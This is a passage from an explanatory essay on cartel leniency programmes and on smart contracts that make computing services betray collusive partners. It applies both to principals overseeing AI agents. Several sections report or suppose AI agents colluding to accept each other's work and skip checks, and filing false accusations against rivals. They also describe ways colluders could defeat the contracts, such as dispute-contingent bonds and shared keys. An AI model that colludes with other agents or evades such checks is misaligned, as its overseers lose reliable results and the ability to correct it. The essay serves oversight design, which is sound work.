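Colluders who stayed silent may report once circumstances change. Harrington models this by letting the chance of conviction vary from period to period as the authority opens investigations and gathers evidence. The firms see the current chance before they act. They collude while it is low, stop when it gets high, and may then report. Lowering φ, the share of the fine that the first reporter pays, has three effects in this model.

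The deviator amnesty effect makes cheating on a collusive agreement more attractive. If the probability of being fined is p = 0.3 and the fine is 20, a firm that undercuts its partner without reporting expects to pay 6. If a firm that reports pays only a fraction φ = 0.1 of the fine, it can undercut and report at the same time and pay 2.

The cartel amnesty effect instead makes collusion more attractive, because colluders expect to use the programme themselves one day and pay less. If both firms race to report under φ = 0.4, each has an equal chance of paying 8 or 20, an average of 14. Cutting φ to zero lowers that average to 10.

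Harrington calls the third the race to the courthouse effect, in which more leniency raises the penalty that colluders can expect. Suppose p has reached 0.5. If φ = 0.6, a lone reporter would pay 12, so both firms prefer to stay silent and face an expected fine of 10. If the authority lowers φ to 0.4, a lone reporter pays only 8. Both firms now rush to report, and the average fine rises to 14.

When leniency is already generous, the race happens anyway and only the first two effects matter. The effect that helps cheats is larger, because a cheat gets the whole discount at once, while a loyal member gets it only later, if at all, and has to compete with the others for it. Full immunity is therefore usually best. Harrington found an exception in which the first reporter should pay 57% of the fine, but it required very strong cases to be far more common than weak ones. Even in that exception,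 the probability of collusion in the first period was about 0.0005 under the best policy and 0.0007 under full immunity. In 27 examples with more ordinary assumptions, full immunity was always best.

He argues against leniency for later reporters on the same grounds. A firm that cheats while the others are still loyal will always be the first to report, so a discount for the second reporter can't encourage cheating. It only reduces what loyal members expect to pay if the cartel collapses.

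### How much to offer and when

Economists disagree more about rewards and about leniency for firms that report only after an investigation has begun. Motta and Polo (2003) made an early, cautious case for leniency in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*. In *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, Chen and Rey (2012) later worked out how much leniency to offer when colluders try to exploit the programme.

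| Model | Amount of leniency | Rewards | Reports during an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motta and Polo | Reduced fines for all who cooperate, if the authority's budget is limited | No | Essential |
| Spagnolo | Full immunity for the first reporter | Yes, from the others' fines | Not considered |
| Aubert and colleagues | Full immunity for the first reporter | Yes, for firms and employees | Better to reward reports made earlier |
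| Harrington | Usually full immunity for the first reporter | Not considered | Accept unless the case is already strong |
| Chen and Rey | Limited so that colluders don't report by agreement | Yes, if detection is unlikely | Accept if the investigation would probably fail |

Motta and Polo's conclusions follow from the assumption that the authority can't convict a firm that has broken with the cartel. Such a firm has no fine to escape, so it has no use for leniency. In their model, firms report only after an investigation opens, and only as part of the cartel's own plan. Their reports let the authority skip a costly prosecution and move on to new cases. An authority with enough money to deter cartels through inspections and fines would do better to offer no leniency. Spagnolo considers the assumption unrealistic, since a firm that cheats on the agreement today took part in it yesterday. If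 a cheat can be liable, leniency offered before any investigation also has an effect.

Rewards can bring back the problem of colluders who report by agreement, even when only the first reporter gets leniency. Suppose two firms collude in every period, report together and leave it to chance who is first. If the reward equals the partner's fine, one firm gains 20 and the other loses 20, so on average the fine costs them nothing. Aubert and colleagues calculate that this is more profitable than colluding without reporting whenever the reward exceeds (1 − 2p)F, which is 16 in the numerical case. They don't expect it to happen in practice, because an authority would watch an industry closely after a report and executives wouldn't willingly go to prison. AI agents can't be imprisoned, so a principal would have to rely on watching them closely.

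Chen and Rey take the danger more seriously and let firms collude again straight after a report. The authority then has to offer enough to tempt a cheat but not so much that reporting by agreement becomes sustainable. They express leniency as a share x of the fine, where x = 1 cancels it and anything above 1 includes a reward. The best level is

x = (1 − p)/(1 − δ/2).

With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, x is about 1.64, so the first reporter escapes its own fine and receives a reward equal to 64% of that fine. Under this policy, breaking the cartel in the earlier table takes a fine of about 49, compared with 40 if the reporter gets the partner's whole fine. But the larger reward works only if the colluders can't start again. Leniency and inspections are also substitutes in Chen and Rey's formula, since the best reward shrinks as p rises and disappears once p reaches δ/2.

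Chen and Rey show that letting firms use the programme only once, to stop the abuse, would make it useless. The firms could report their first cartel together, use up their eligibility and then collude again, knowing that none of them could gain by reporting. Watching exposed colluders closely for a while works better. It makes reporting by agreement less attractive, so the principal can safely offer larger rewards.

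Whether an authority should accept reports after an investigation has started depends on how likely the investigation is to succeed without them. Chen and Rey find that for patient firms, with a discount factor δ above two thirds, continuing to offer leniency is worthwhile if the investigation would probably fail otherwise. For less patient firms, it is worthwhile only if investigations are also frequent. If the authority is likely to win anyway, a late offer mainly reduces the penalty for colluding. Harrington likewise advises refusing leniency when the evidence is strong, and always granting it when the chance of winning without an insider is below one half.

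Aubert and colleagues also propose paying employees who report a cartel. A colluding firm then has to pay each informed employee to keep quiet, while an innocent firm pays nothing. In the numerical case with δ = 0.9, breaking the cartel took a reward of 60 for a firm. If each firm instead has five informed employees who are replaced every period, and a firm that reports gets full immunity, a bounty of just over 1.2 per employee is enough. Buying the employees' silence then costs a colluding firm 6 per period and reduces its net profit from 8 to 2. If the same five employees stay permanently, the bounty has to exceed 12 per employee, because the firm only has to buy their silence once. Both figures assume that the authority can protect informers from retaliation. Otherwise, the bounties would have to be larger.

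The American and European programmes also differ on whether a cartel's ringleader may apply for leniency. Spagnolo reports that the American programme excludes ringleaders, whereas the European one has accepted them since 2002 unless they forced others to join. When ringleaders are excluded, the other members know that the ringleader will never report. Aubert and colleagues point out that admitting ringleaders also makes firms wary of invitations to collude, since the firm inviting them might plan to report the cartel.

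### Discounts for later reporters

Most of the models above assume that one report proves the case. In *Optimal Leniency Programs when Firms Have Cumulative and Asymmetric Evidence* (Blatter, Emons and Sticher, 2014), each further report only makes a conviction more likely, so a second reporter can still add useful evidence.

Landeo and Spier study leniency that depends on the order in which offenders report, for groups that commit a single harmful act rather than run a lasting cartel. The best policy in their model is a series of reduced penalties. A discount for the second reporter can save a trial with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose the fine is 20 and the first report raises the chance of convicting the partner to 0.7. The partner then expects to pay 14 if it stays silent, so the principal can get it to report by charging slightly less than 14. Charging only 5 would weaken deterrence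 more than is needed to get the report.

The European Commission used such a scale in its 2016 decision on truck makers. MAN revealed a cartel that had lasted 14 years and paid nothing instead of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco cooperated later and got leniency discounts of 40%, 30% and 10%. Together with DAF, which got no leniency discount, they paid about €2.9 billion.

American law formally offers amnesty only to the first firm to report, but later ones can still bargain. *Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2016) cites an estimate that the second cartel member to plead guilty received an average discount of 75% from the maximum recommended sentence. If firms expect the penalty for coming second to be much smaller than the official rule suggests, they have less reason to hurry.

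### Experiments on cartels and leniency

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count the cartels that never form, which no authority can do. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2006) ran one of the first such experiments, described in Spagnolo's survey. Players set prices once, in a market where the lowest-priced seller gets all the customers. In different versions, a firm that reported its cartel got no reduction in its fine, a reduced fine, or a share of the others' fines as a reward. The reward did not increase deterrence.

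Spagnolo doubts that this result is good evidence about real cartels. The players had only one round to understand complicated rules. The fine was 10% of revenue, so a firm that had lost all its customers to a cheat would pay nothing if it reported the cartel, even without leniency. Players used the threat of reporting to deter each other from cheating, so the legal penalty ended up supporting the collusion.

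In *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) had people play a game repeatedly and charged them one point to report. The first player to report paid no fine, the second paid half and any others paid in full. Players formed fewer cartels under leniency, and the cartels that did form broke up sooner. But after a conviction, players went back to colluding as often as they did without leniency. Spagnolo thinks this was because the experiment had no heavier penalties or closer monitoring for repeat offenders.

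The same experiment also tested overgenerous leniency. Chen and Rey calculate that for the experiment's detection rate of 0.4 and discount factor of 0.8, the best policy is full immunity without a reward. Under that policy, no players colluded and reported by agreement. In another version, a lone reporter still got full immunity, but if both players reported, each got 90% off. More than 70% of the players then colluded and reported in every period, so they evidently found the loophole that the theory predicts when the discount for joint reports is generous.

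Limiting leniency to the first reporter may matter less to people than the models suggest. In an experiment by Hamaguchi and Kawagoe (2005), players reported about as often when every reporter could get leniency as when only the first could. Larger cartels were easier to break. But every player started in a cartel, so the experiment could test only whether leniency ended collusion, not whether it discouraged people from starting.

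Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Ordered Leniency*, tested their own scheme and found that players raced to report under both mild and strong leniency. The result for mild leniency is more informative because their theory allows silence as an equilibrium there. The players did not reliably reach the outcome that was best for them as a group.

A policy should be judged by the prices that the remaining cartels charge as well as by the number of cartels, since customers care about those prices. In an experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices they charged. Players were willing to report a cheat as punishment even though they would be fined too, which discouraged undercutting. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further, but those that survived became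 more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters paid rewards, which led players to report systematically.

Simulations by Chen and Harrington (2007), which Spagnolo summarises, are more favourable to leniency without rewards. Generous leniency reduced the prices of surviving cartels. A firm that cheated could escape its fine, so the cartel had to set a lower price to make cheating less tempting. Moderate leniency could instead stabilise cartels, because firms used it only to punish a member that had already cheated.

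### Applications since the reforms

The United States made its programme much more generous in 1993. A firm that reported before any investigation now got full immunity automatically, as did its cooperating employees. The first firm to report could also get immunity during an investigation if the authorities did not yet have enough evidence to make a conviction likely. According to Spagnolo, applications increased more than tenfold. The European Union's first programme, from 1996, left the size of the discount uncertain and attracted few firms. After a 2002 revision made immunity for the first reporter almost automatic, applications there also rose about tenfold.

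Both increases suggest that firms respond to a clear promise of leniency. But fines rose in the same years, and American executives also faced longer prison sentences, so we can't tell how much of the increases the promise caused. The increases also don't show that fewer cartels formed.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for signs of deterrence in the timing of American cartel cases. If the 1993 reform made existing cartels easier to discover, the number of discoveries should jump at once. If it also discouraged new cartels, the number should later fall below its old level because fewer would remain to be found. Miller found this pattern in twenty years of cases. It is better evidence of deterrence than a rise in leniency applications, although it still relies on a model of how undiscovered cartels form and end. Brenner (2005) found that Europe's weaker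 1996 programme brought in more information from cartel members but showed no sign of greater deterrence.

*The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023) describes a fall in applications in many countries after 2015. One explanation is that a firm with immunity from fines may still have to compensate customers. In the reporting game, such claims raise φ above the share that the authority promises. Spagnolo writes that this worried American officials long before the decline, because a successful applicant could owe three times the damage suffered by its own customers and those of its partners. A 2004 law limited the applicant's liability to the actual damage from its own sales and left the other cartel members to bear the rest.

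Firms that operate in many countries also have to apply to several authorities, and one authority's refusal can undo the benefit of the leniency promised by the others. Authorities may also have come to rely on applicants and carried out fewer inspections, which would lower p and make silence safer. Successful deterrence would reduce applications too. A principal that sees fewer reports should inspect more if its agents have stopped fearing detection, but it can leave the scheme alone if they have stopped colluding.

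## Contracts that reward betrayal between two computing services

Leniency works poorly when firms doubt the authority's promise, as they did under the first American programme. A client and a computing service that deal only over the internet have even less reason to rely on promises. They can instead use a smart contract, a program on a public ledger (a blockchain) that holds the parties' money and pays it out automatically under the conditions in its code. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed a set of smart contracts that make two services betray each other rather than collude.

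In this design, the client can't check the result of a computation on its own, so it gives the same task to two cloud services and compares their answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. The client accepts matching answers, so a wrong answer gets through only when both services send the same one.

A client could avoid this weakness by hiring more services or demanding a cryptographic proof that the answer is correct, but both are expensive. Dong and colleagues estimate that such proofs cost between a thousand and a billion times as much as the computation itself. They also estimate that companies save 50% to 69% by moving their computing to the cloud. At those savings, paying for every task twice costs no more than running their own machines, but paying three times would usually cost more.

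The example below uses one set of numbers for all three contracts.

| Amount | Symbol | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the job, per service | w | 10 | at least c |
| Cost of doing the computation | c | 6 | |
| Arbitration fee | h | 25 | above 2w = 20 |
| Deposit, per service | D | 40 | above c + h = 31 |
| Bribe | b | 2 | below c = 6 |
| Colluders' bond, per service | t | 60 | above 57 |

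### The Prisoner's contract

The client and both services sign the first contract. Each service deposits 40 to get the job, and the client pays in 45, which covers both payments and one arbitration fee. If the two answers arrive on time and match, each service gets its payment of 10 and its deposit back.

If the answers differ, or only one arrives, the client calls in a trusted third party, the arbitrator, to redo the computation. The scheme only makes sense if the arbitrator's fee is above 20, since otherwise the client would go straight to the arbitrator. A service that sent a wrong answer or none loses its deposit. If the other service was right, it gets its pay, its own deposit back and what remains of the cheat's deposit after the arbitration fee, here 40 − 25 = 15. If both were wrong, the client keeps both deposits. If the client has done nothing by a final deadline, the contract pays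 every service that answered.

The table shows what one service earns, depending on both answers. A service that cheats saves the 6 that the computation would have cost.

| This service sends | Other sends the correct answer | Other sends the agreed wrong answer | Other sends something else or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| The agreed wrong answer | −40 | 10 | −40 |
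| Something else or nothing | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The correct answer is best in every column, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each service does better by being honest whatever the other does. The contract is named after the prisoner's dilemma because both services would still be better off cheating together (10 each instead of 4).

The deposit has to be large enough for this to work. A service whose partner cheats earns w − c + D − h by being honest and w by going along, so honesty pays if

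D > c + h.

With a deposit of 30, the honest service would earn only 9, and both services sending the same wrong answer would become an equilibrium.

A dispute costs the client nothing extra. If one service cheats, the client pays 10 for one correct answer, because the cheating service's deposit covers the arbitrator and the bonus. Dong and colleagues contrast this with a scheme by Belenkiy and colleagues (2008), which also rewarded the honest server but made the client pay for the bounty and the recomputation.

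### The Colluder's contract

The dilemma persists only while neither service can commit itself to cheating. A price-fixing cartel can't ask a court to enforce its agreement, but two services can enforce theirs with a smart contract. Dong and colleagues wrote such a contract to show that the Prisoner's contract alone isn't enough.

One service, the ringleader, proposes a wrong answer that both will send. Each puts up a bond of 60, and the ringleader adds a bribe of 2. If both send the agreed answer, they get their bonds back and the follower keeps the bribe. If only one sends it, that service gets all the money. If neither sends it, the contract returns the bonds and the bribe. The table gives the ringleader's payoff first and the follower's second.

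| | Follower sends the correct answer | Follower sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ringleader sends the correct answer | 4, 4 | −43, 22 |
| Ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer | 20, −41 | 8, 12 |

Both services now do best by cheating. The ringleader gains from proposing the plan as long as the bribe is smaller than the cost of the computation. Here it pays a bribe of 2 to save 6 on computation. The bribe isn't necessary, because even without it the follower would earn 10 instead of 4.

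Betrayal stops paying at a fairly small bond. A follower whose partner cheats earns 12 by staying loyal and 19 − t by sending the correct answer, so a bond above 7 keeps it loyal. The ringleader earns 8 or 17 − t, so it needs a bond above 9. But at 10, the two services could still settle on honesty, because neither wants to be the only one cheating. A bond above 42 removes this second equilibrium. Dong and colleagues require still more:

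t > (w − c + D − h) + D − b,

which is 57 here. Above that level, sending the agreed answer is the follower's best choice even if the ringleader sends some third answer that nobody agreed on.

The client can't solve this by raising the deposit, D. Each extra unit of D raises the required bond by two, but colluders who keep their agreement get their bonds back, so a larger bond costs them only the temporary use of the money. If the client offered a bigger bonus for honesty, the colluders could raise the bond to match. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017), the team's account for general readers, calls this an endless loop.

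### The Traitor's contract

In the third contract, the client pays one service to follow the collusive plan exactly and report it, instead of trying to outbid the bond. If the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid in its 62, the follower takes these steps:

1. Before signing, it tells the client about the plan.
2. It signs the Traitor's contract with the client. The follower pays in 25, the price of arbitration, and the client pays in 65.
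3. It signs the Colluder's contract and puts up its bond.
4. It sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract and the correct answer under the Traitor's contract.

The client now calls the arbitrator even though the two official answers match. The arbitrator finds that both services cheated, and both lose their deposits. Since the follower also supplied the correct answer, it gets back its 25 and collects the client's 65. Of the 65, 40 replaces its lost deposit, 10 is its pay for the job, and 15 is what remains of the ringleader's deposit after the arbitration fee. If the ringleader carries out its plan, the follower's options compare as follows.

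| The follower's choice | Follower | Ringleader |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, after which both work honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Collude and stay loyal | 12 | 8 |
| Collude, then openly send the correct answer | −41 | 20 |
| Collude, report and give the client the correct answer | 21 | −42 |
| Collude, report and give the client a wrong answer | −38 | −42 |

The bond no longer deters the follower from reporting because the Colluder's contract checks only the official answers, and the follower has sent the one it promised. Without the client's compensation, a follower that reported would lose its deposit if it kept to the plan, or its bond if it sent the correct answer officially.

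The follower earns 21 − 12 = 9 more by reporting than by staying loyal, and the colluders can't change that difference by adjusting their own terms. The follower collects the bribe and recovers its bond in both cases, so b and t cancel out, leaving D − c − h. A deposit large enough to make honesty pay under the Prisoner's contract therefore also makes reporting pay here. In the reporting game's terms, the bond was a way to impose a retaliation loss L of 60 on a traitor, and this contract brings L back to zero.

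The ringleader can work this out beforehand. It gets −42 if it proposes the plan, or −43 if it then backs out and sends the correct answer, compared with 4 if it proposes nothing. It therefore makes no proposal, both services do the work, and there is no collusion to report.

Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium of the full game, provided the deposit, bribe and bond meet the conditions above. This stricter kind of equilibrium requires each party's plan to be its best choice at every point of the game, even points the parties never reach, given what it believes has happened so far. That requirement rules out empty threats. The result is weaker than a proof of a dominant strategy, because the ringleader holds back only if it expects the follower to report. A ringleader that thought the follower loyal or slow-witted would still propose the plan, and the client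 would then depend on the follower to see that it gains by reporting.

The client's promise is much firmer than an authority's promise to a cartel member, because the client has already put 65 into the contract when the follower signs the Colluder's contract. If the client fails to settle in time, the follower can claim all of it.

### Why only one service is forgiven

The client signs the Traitor's contract only with the first service to report, like a cartel authority with a first-reporter rule. Dong and colleagues say briefly that forgiving both members of a two-member group would be too generous. Suppose, with the same numbers, that both services could report and collect 65 each. Ignoring the bribe, each would lose its deposit of 40, spend 6 on the computation and end up with 19, compared with 4 for honest work, so the services would collude just to report each other. The client would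 receive 80 in deposits and pay out 155, so a job that should cost 20 would cost it 75.

If the client only refunded the deposits and paid for the work, each service would earn 4, the same as if it had been honest. The ringleader would then risk only the bribe by proposing a plan.

The ringleader might try to report its own plot before the follower does. The follower would then find that the client had already signed with someone else. Under Dong and colleagues' procedure, the follower would do the job honestly instead of signing the Colluder's contract, so the ringleader would have reported collusion that never took place.

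If the arbitrator finds both official answers correct, the reporter forfeits the 25 it paid in, which reimburses the client for the arbitration. An honest service that invents an accusation therefore ends up with 4 − 25 = −21. A service reporting real collusion has to wait for the ringleader's signature, because until then the ringleader could still back out and send the correct answer, and the reporter would lose its 25.

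The client doesn't have to judge the accusation. A reporter can hand over the address of the Colluder's contract or the agreed wrong answer, but the client signs even if this evidence is weak, because the payments depend only on the arbitrator's verdict on the answers.

The same feature does not deter one kind of collusion. Suppose one service does the computation and sells the result to the other for 3. Both send the correct answer and each earns 7 instead of 4, while the client pays for two computations and gets one. If the buyer reported this, the arbitrator would find two correct answers and the buyer would lose its 25. The arrangement is risky without a bond, because the seller could pass on a wrong answer and collect the bonus for being the only honest service. A bond would make it fairly safe. The client still gets a correct answer as long as the seller makes no mistake, but it no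 longer has an independent check.

### Assumptions behind the proof

The arbitrator must be trustworthy and able to redo the task, and the task must have a single right answer, so that two honest services always agree. If a program makes random choices, Dong and colleagues suggest fixing them in advance. A single right answer would be hard to arrange for much of what language-model agents do, since two honest agents can write different programs that both work.

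The right answer must also be hard to guess. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives an example from image recognition, where a lazy service can always reply that it found no object. Two services that do this will match without ever having talked. Suppose the lazy reply is right with probability q and the other service uses it. An honest service then earns 4 if the reply happens to be right and 19 if it is wrong, while a lazy one earns 10. Honesty is better only if

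4q + 19(1 − q) > 10,

so q has to be below 0.6. If the lazy reply is right more than 88% of the time, it is the better choice even against an honest partner. The Traitor's contract does little about this, since nobody has made an agreement that could be reported. A larger deposit helps, as does a task whose answer includes details of the intermediate steps.

The services must also be rational, meaning that they care only about money, are risk-neutral, and think through every branch of the game. Dong and colleagues consider this realistic for companies, which are more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a client for no reason. They also assume that no outsider pays the services. With the numbers above, a rival of the client could undo the scheme by promising each service more than 9 for getting a wrong answer accepted. To prevent this, the client would have to raise the deposit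 by at least the amount promised.

The contracts treat mistakes as cheating, because intent is hard to prove. This would matter for language-model agents, since the model that Luo and colleagues tested in the joint-task game got about 13% of its tasks wrong. If two honest services erred at that rate, independently, and never made the same mistake, each would lose about 0.8 per job on average. Each would receive about 10.4 in pay and bonuses, but spend 6 on computation and lose 5.2 in deposits. Even with the deposit cut to its minimum of about 31, honest services would lose money, so a client would have to pay more to get anyone to take the job.

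Finally, the proof covers the Colluder's contract only as Dong and colleagues wrote it. They argue that a further counter-contract would be pointless because, once the arbitrator steps in, each service's treatment depends only on its own answer. But colluders could make the bond depend on whether there is a dispute. The client disputes matching answers only if somebody has reported, so the contract could give the follower's bond to the ringleader whenever matching answers are disputed. Reporting would then leave the follower with 21 − 60 = −39, so it would stay loyal.

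A careful follower might refuse those terms, because the ringleader could itself report the plan and take the bond. The colluders could avoid this problem if they could see who had reported. In the published protocol, the client names the reporter's account when it creates the Traitor's contract, and everything on the blockchain is public. The protocol could withstand such a bond only if the client hid that account.

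### Costs on Ethereum

Dong and colleagues put their contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain for smart contracts, in May 2017. These are the total fees for running each contract once.

| Contract | Fees |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's contract, no dispute | $0.65 |
| Prisoner's contract, with a dispute | $0.88 |
| Colluder's contract | $0.42 |
| Traitor's contract | $0.53 |

Much of this cost comes from storing the contract's code. Setting up a new Prisoner's contract cost about 40 cents, while resetting an old one for another job cost about one cent. Fees also depend on the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, which rose from about $90 to $360 within six months of the trial, according to Newcastle University. The researchers expected fees to rise less than ether's price because an update to Ethereum had made the cryptographic steps cheaper.

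Because the ledger is public, each service posts its answer in a sealed form, called a commitment, which hides the value and prevents the service from changing it later. The service privately sends the client the key to open the commitment. The client can then prove to the network that two sealed answers are equal without revealing them, and the arbitrator can likewise prove that an answer is wrong without revealing it.

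The trial shows that the contracts run and are cheap to use for a large job. It did not test how services behave with their own money at stake, so the claim that they would stay honest rests on the proof. The measured fees also exclude the cost of tying up money in deposits. A service with a hundred such jobs at once would have 4,000 in deposits to earn a total profit of 400. Dong and colleagues suggest pooling contracts or buying insurance, but leave the details and the case of a dishonest client to later work.

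The paper also explains why its contracts don't rely on reputation alone. A client could have the services sign their answers, then publish the evidence if one turned out to be wrong. But the client would first have to discover the error, which collusion prevents, and a service with a damaged reputation might change its name. Changing its name wouldn't protect a service's deposit, because the contract already holds the money when the cheating is discovered.

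### Repeated jobs and larger groups

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls the results of this approach promising. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) builds the Prisoner's and Traitor's contracts into a protocol for private set intersection, in which parties find the entries their data sets have in common without revealing the rest. Liu and Zhang apply game theory to a related problem. They pay a few executors to run demanding smart contracts, instead of having every computer on the blockchain run them, and also consider collusion among the executors.

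The main published criticism concerns services that work together repeatedly. Wang, Ren and Song, in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification*, argue that deposits stop working in that case, because the profits from collusion add up and the services come to trust each other. The example bears this out. A loyal follower earns 12 per job instead of 4, so reporting costs it 8 on every later job. With a discount factor of δ, the future gain from loyalty is

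V = 8δ/(1 − δ).

This exceeds the 9 gained by reporting once δ is above about 0.53. At δ = 0.9, V is 72, and the client would need a deposit above 103 to make reporting worthwhile. At δ = 0.99, the deposit would have to be above 823 for a job that pays 10.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a reputation certificate, which a contract updates after each job and later clients consult. A service caught colluding loses future work worth more than its collusive profits. V then benefits the client, provided that a service can't get a new certificate under another name. They also let a service report an attempt at collusion before it signs any colluders' contract, so it has no bond at stake. In their view, this resolves a "secrecy dilemma" in earlier schemes. But when a service reports this early, there is no wrong answer yet for an arbitrator to check, so the client has to rely on other evidence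 that the attempt was real.

Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021) argue in *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* that all earlier schemes of this kind with proven correctness fail when a smart contract runs them, because one service can wait for the other's answer to appear and copy it. The sealed answers in Dong and colleagues' implementation should prevent the simplest version of this, since a service that copies a sealed answer can't open it without the key, but the other service could still share that key.

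Extending the scheme to more services is harder because members of a larger group may pool their money, though even two services could do this. In the example, the two services together earn 20 if both stay loyal, 8 if both are honest and −21 if one reports the other. A pair that shared its profits would never report, however large the traitor's reward, because most of that reward comes from the partner's deposit. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each service acts only for itself.

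Biçer and Küpçü (2026) write in *Delegate* that earlier schemes either handle only two contractors or lack a proof of security against coalitions whose members cooperate fully. They present a protocol for many contractors and prove it secure against coalitions. The protocol also uses commitments to prevent contractors from copying answers, which previous schemes had only made unprofitable.

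## What the principal must be able to verify

The contracts between two computing services work only because a trusted arbitrator can redo the computation. Any principal that relies on reports must be able to check them, but it has to run a check only when an agent reports something. If a principal oversees 1,000 jobs and a thorough check costs $25, checking every job costs $25,000, while checking the 20 that agents report costs $500. A scheme that deters collusion will produce few reports, so the principal can use checks that would be too slow and expensive for constant monitoring.

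The principal loses this advantage if it can't tell true reports from false ones. Most checks are only partly reliable, so the principal needs to know how much error a scheme can tolerate.

### How large the reward can be

Let v be the probability that the principal accepts a true report, and ε the probability that it accepts a false one. The reporter earns R if the principal accepts its report and loses a deposit D if the principal rejects it. An agent that invents an offence can then expect εR − (1 − ε)D, which is a loss as long as

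R < (1 − ε)D/ε.

Now take an agent with a real offence to report. Assume that it pays no fine for its own part, and that any report ends the collusion, even one that the principal rejects. In the notation of the reporting game, reporting is worth g + vR − (1 − v)D − L and silence is worth g + V − pF, so the agent reports if

R > (V + L − pF + (1 − v)D)/v.

The reward has to lie between these two limits. With D = 20, v = 0.8, V = 5, L = 0 and pF = 2, the lower limit is 8.75. If the principal accepts one false report in ten (ε = 0.1), the upper limit is 180. If it accepts seven in ten (ε = 0.7), the upper limit falls to about 8.6, which is below the lower limit, so any reward large enough to bring out true reports also makes false reports worthwhile.

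The principal can change v and ε by demanding more or less evidence. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Check | v | ε | Reward must exceed | Reward must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.95 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.75 | 180 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.02 | 26 | 980 |
| Nearly uninformative | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8.75 | 8.6 |

A strict check protects innocent agents, but an honest reporter then loses its deposit half the time and needs a larger reward to make up for the risk.

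Raising the deposit can rescue a poor check. It raises both limits, but the upper one rises faster whenever v is greater than ε. Some reward will work if

D > ε(V + L − pF)/(v − ε).

A deposit just above 21 is enough at ε = 0.7, but it has to exceed 237 at ε = 0.79. In theory, any check that accepts true reports more often than false ones is therefore good enough, provided agents can afford the deposit. But the deposit only discourages false reports from agents that weigh their expected payoff. With such a poor check, the principal would still punish innocent agents for most of the false reports it received from malicious or mistaken agents.

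Retaliation makes accurate checks more important. At ε = 0.4, the deposit has to exceed 3 if nobody retaliates and 23 if retaliation lowers the reporter's payoff by 20. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, make a similar argument about people who report their employers. Severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which in turn call for tougher penalties for false reports. They conclude that reward programmes aren't viable where courts are imprecise or the penalties for lying are mild.

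According to a VoxEU column by economists who have modelled these rewards, American evidence suggests that fabricated reports have not been a major problem. This is somewhat reassuring for human schemes, but people who invent charges risk their jobs and reputations, whereas a language-model agent loses almost nothing by writing a thousand accusations unless each one requires a deposit. The agent may also have a motive other than the reward, as Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports against competitors. If harming a rival is worth B to the reporter, the upper limit on R falls by B.

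The colluders' own deposits are an obvious source of money for the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose this for robots and other physical agents. The first valid reporter in a group of n colluders gets the deposits of the other n − 1, and a reporter whose claim fails loses a deposit of the same size. They argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable. However, the reward grows along with the deposit. Substituting R = (n − 1)D into the first limit gives

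(n − 1)D < (1 − ε)D/ε,

and D cancels, leaving ε < 1/n. With two alleged colluders, including the reporter, the principal must accept fewer than half of false reports. With five, it must accept fewer than one in five, however large the deposits are. In a system of ten agents, a liar could accuse all nine others and profit if ε were above 0.1. The principal could prevent this by paying out only part of the confiscated money, or by asking for one deposit per agent accused, which would bring the condition back to ε < 0.5.

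### What different kinds of evidence prove

How low ε can be depends on what a reporter can hand over. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A recomputed answer | The partner's answer was wrong | Doesn't show that anyone agreed on it |
| A log the partner signed | The partner sent those messages | The reporter can leave messages out, and colluders can avoid signing |
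| A correct prediction of the partners' next action | The reporter knew or guessed what they would do | The partners may be easy to predict, or may drop the plan |
| A transcript the reporter could have written | Nothing by itself | A language model can invent one in seconds |
| An agent's bare statement | Nothing by itself | Contains little to check |

If the principal can check a report by recomputing the answer, it doesn't have to trust the reporter. A signed log is nearly as good if only the reporter's partner could have used the signing key, but the principal has to use more judgement in reading it, because a few messages out of context can make ordinary planning look like collusion.

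A prediction is better evidence the less likely it is to come true by chance. In the joint-task game, pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents colluded in 85% of episodes, so an outsider who hadn't seen their messages could have predicted that such a pair would accept each other's work. A sealed note giving a competitor's next bid to the cent would be much more convincing. Even then, the reporter may have caused the action it predicted. For example, it could ask an innocent partner to take a certain job and then report that the partner is about to take it as part of a conspiracy. Liu and colleagues' scheme relies on predictions of this kind, and colluders who suspect a report can defeat the scheme by behaving well for a while.

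This ranking applies to reports used as proof, but a report can also show the principal where to look. Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms record messages between agents, their actions, and everything they write to memory. With such records, the principal can use even a bare statement that two agents agreed to skip their checks in episode 6 to find the few pages it needs to read. The reporter's honesty then matters much less, because the principal relies on its own records.

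Without platform records, the evidence has to come from the colluders, who have good reason to destroy it. Managers in cartels nevertheless keep incriminating documents, and Aubert and colleagues suggest that rewards give them a reason to. An AI agent can respond to that incentive only if its memory lasts beyond the current task and its partners can't erase it.

### Collusion that produces its own evidence

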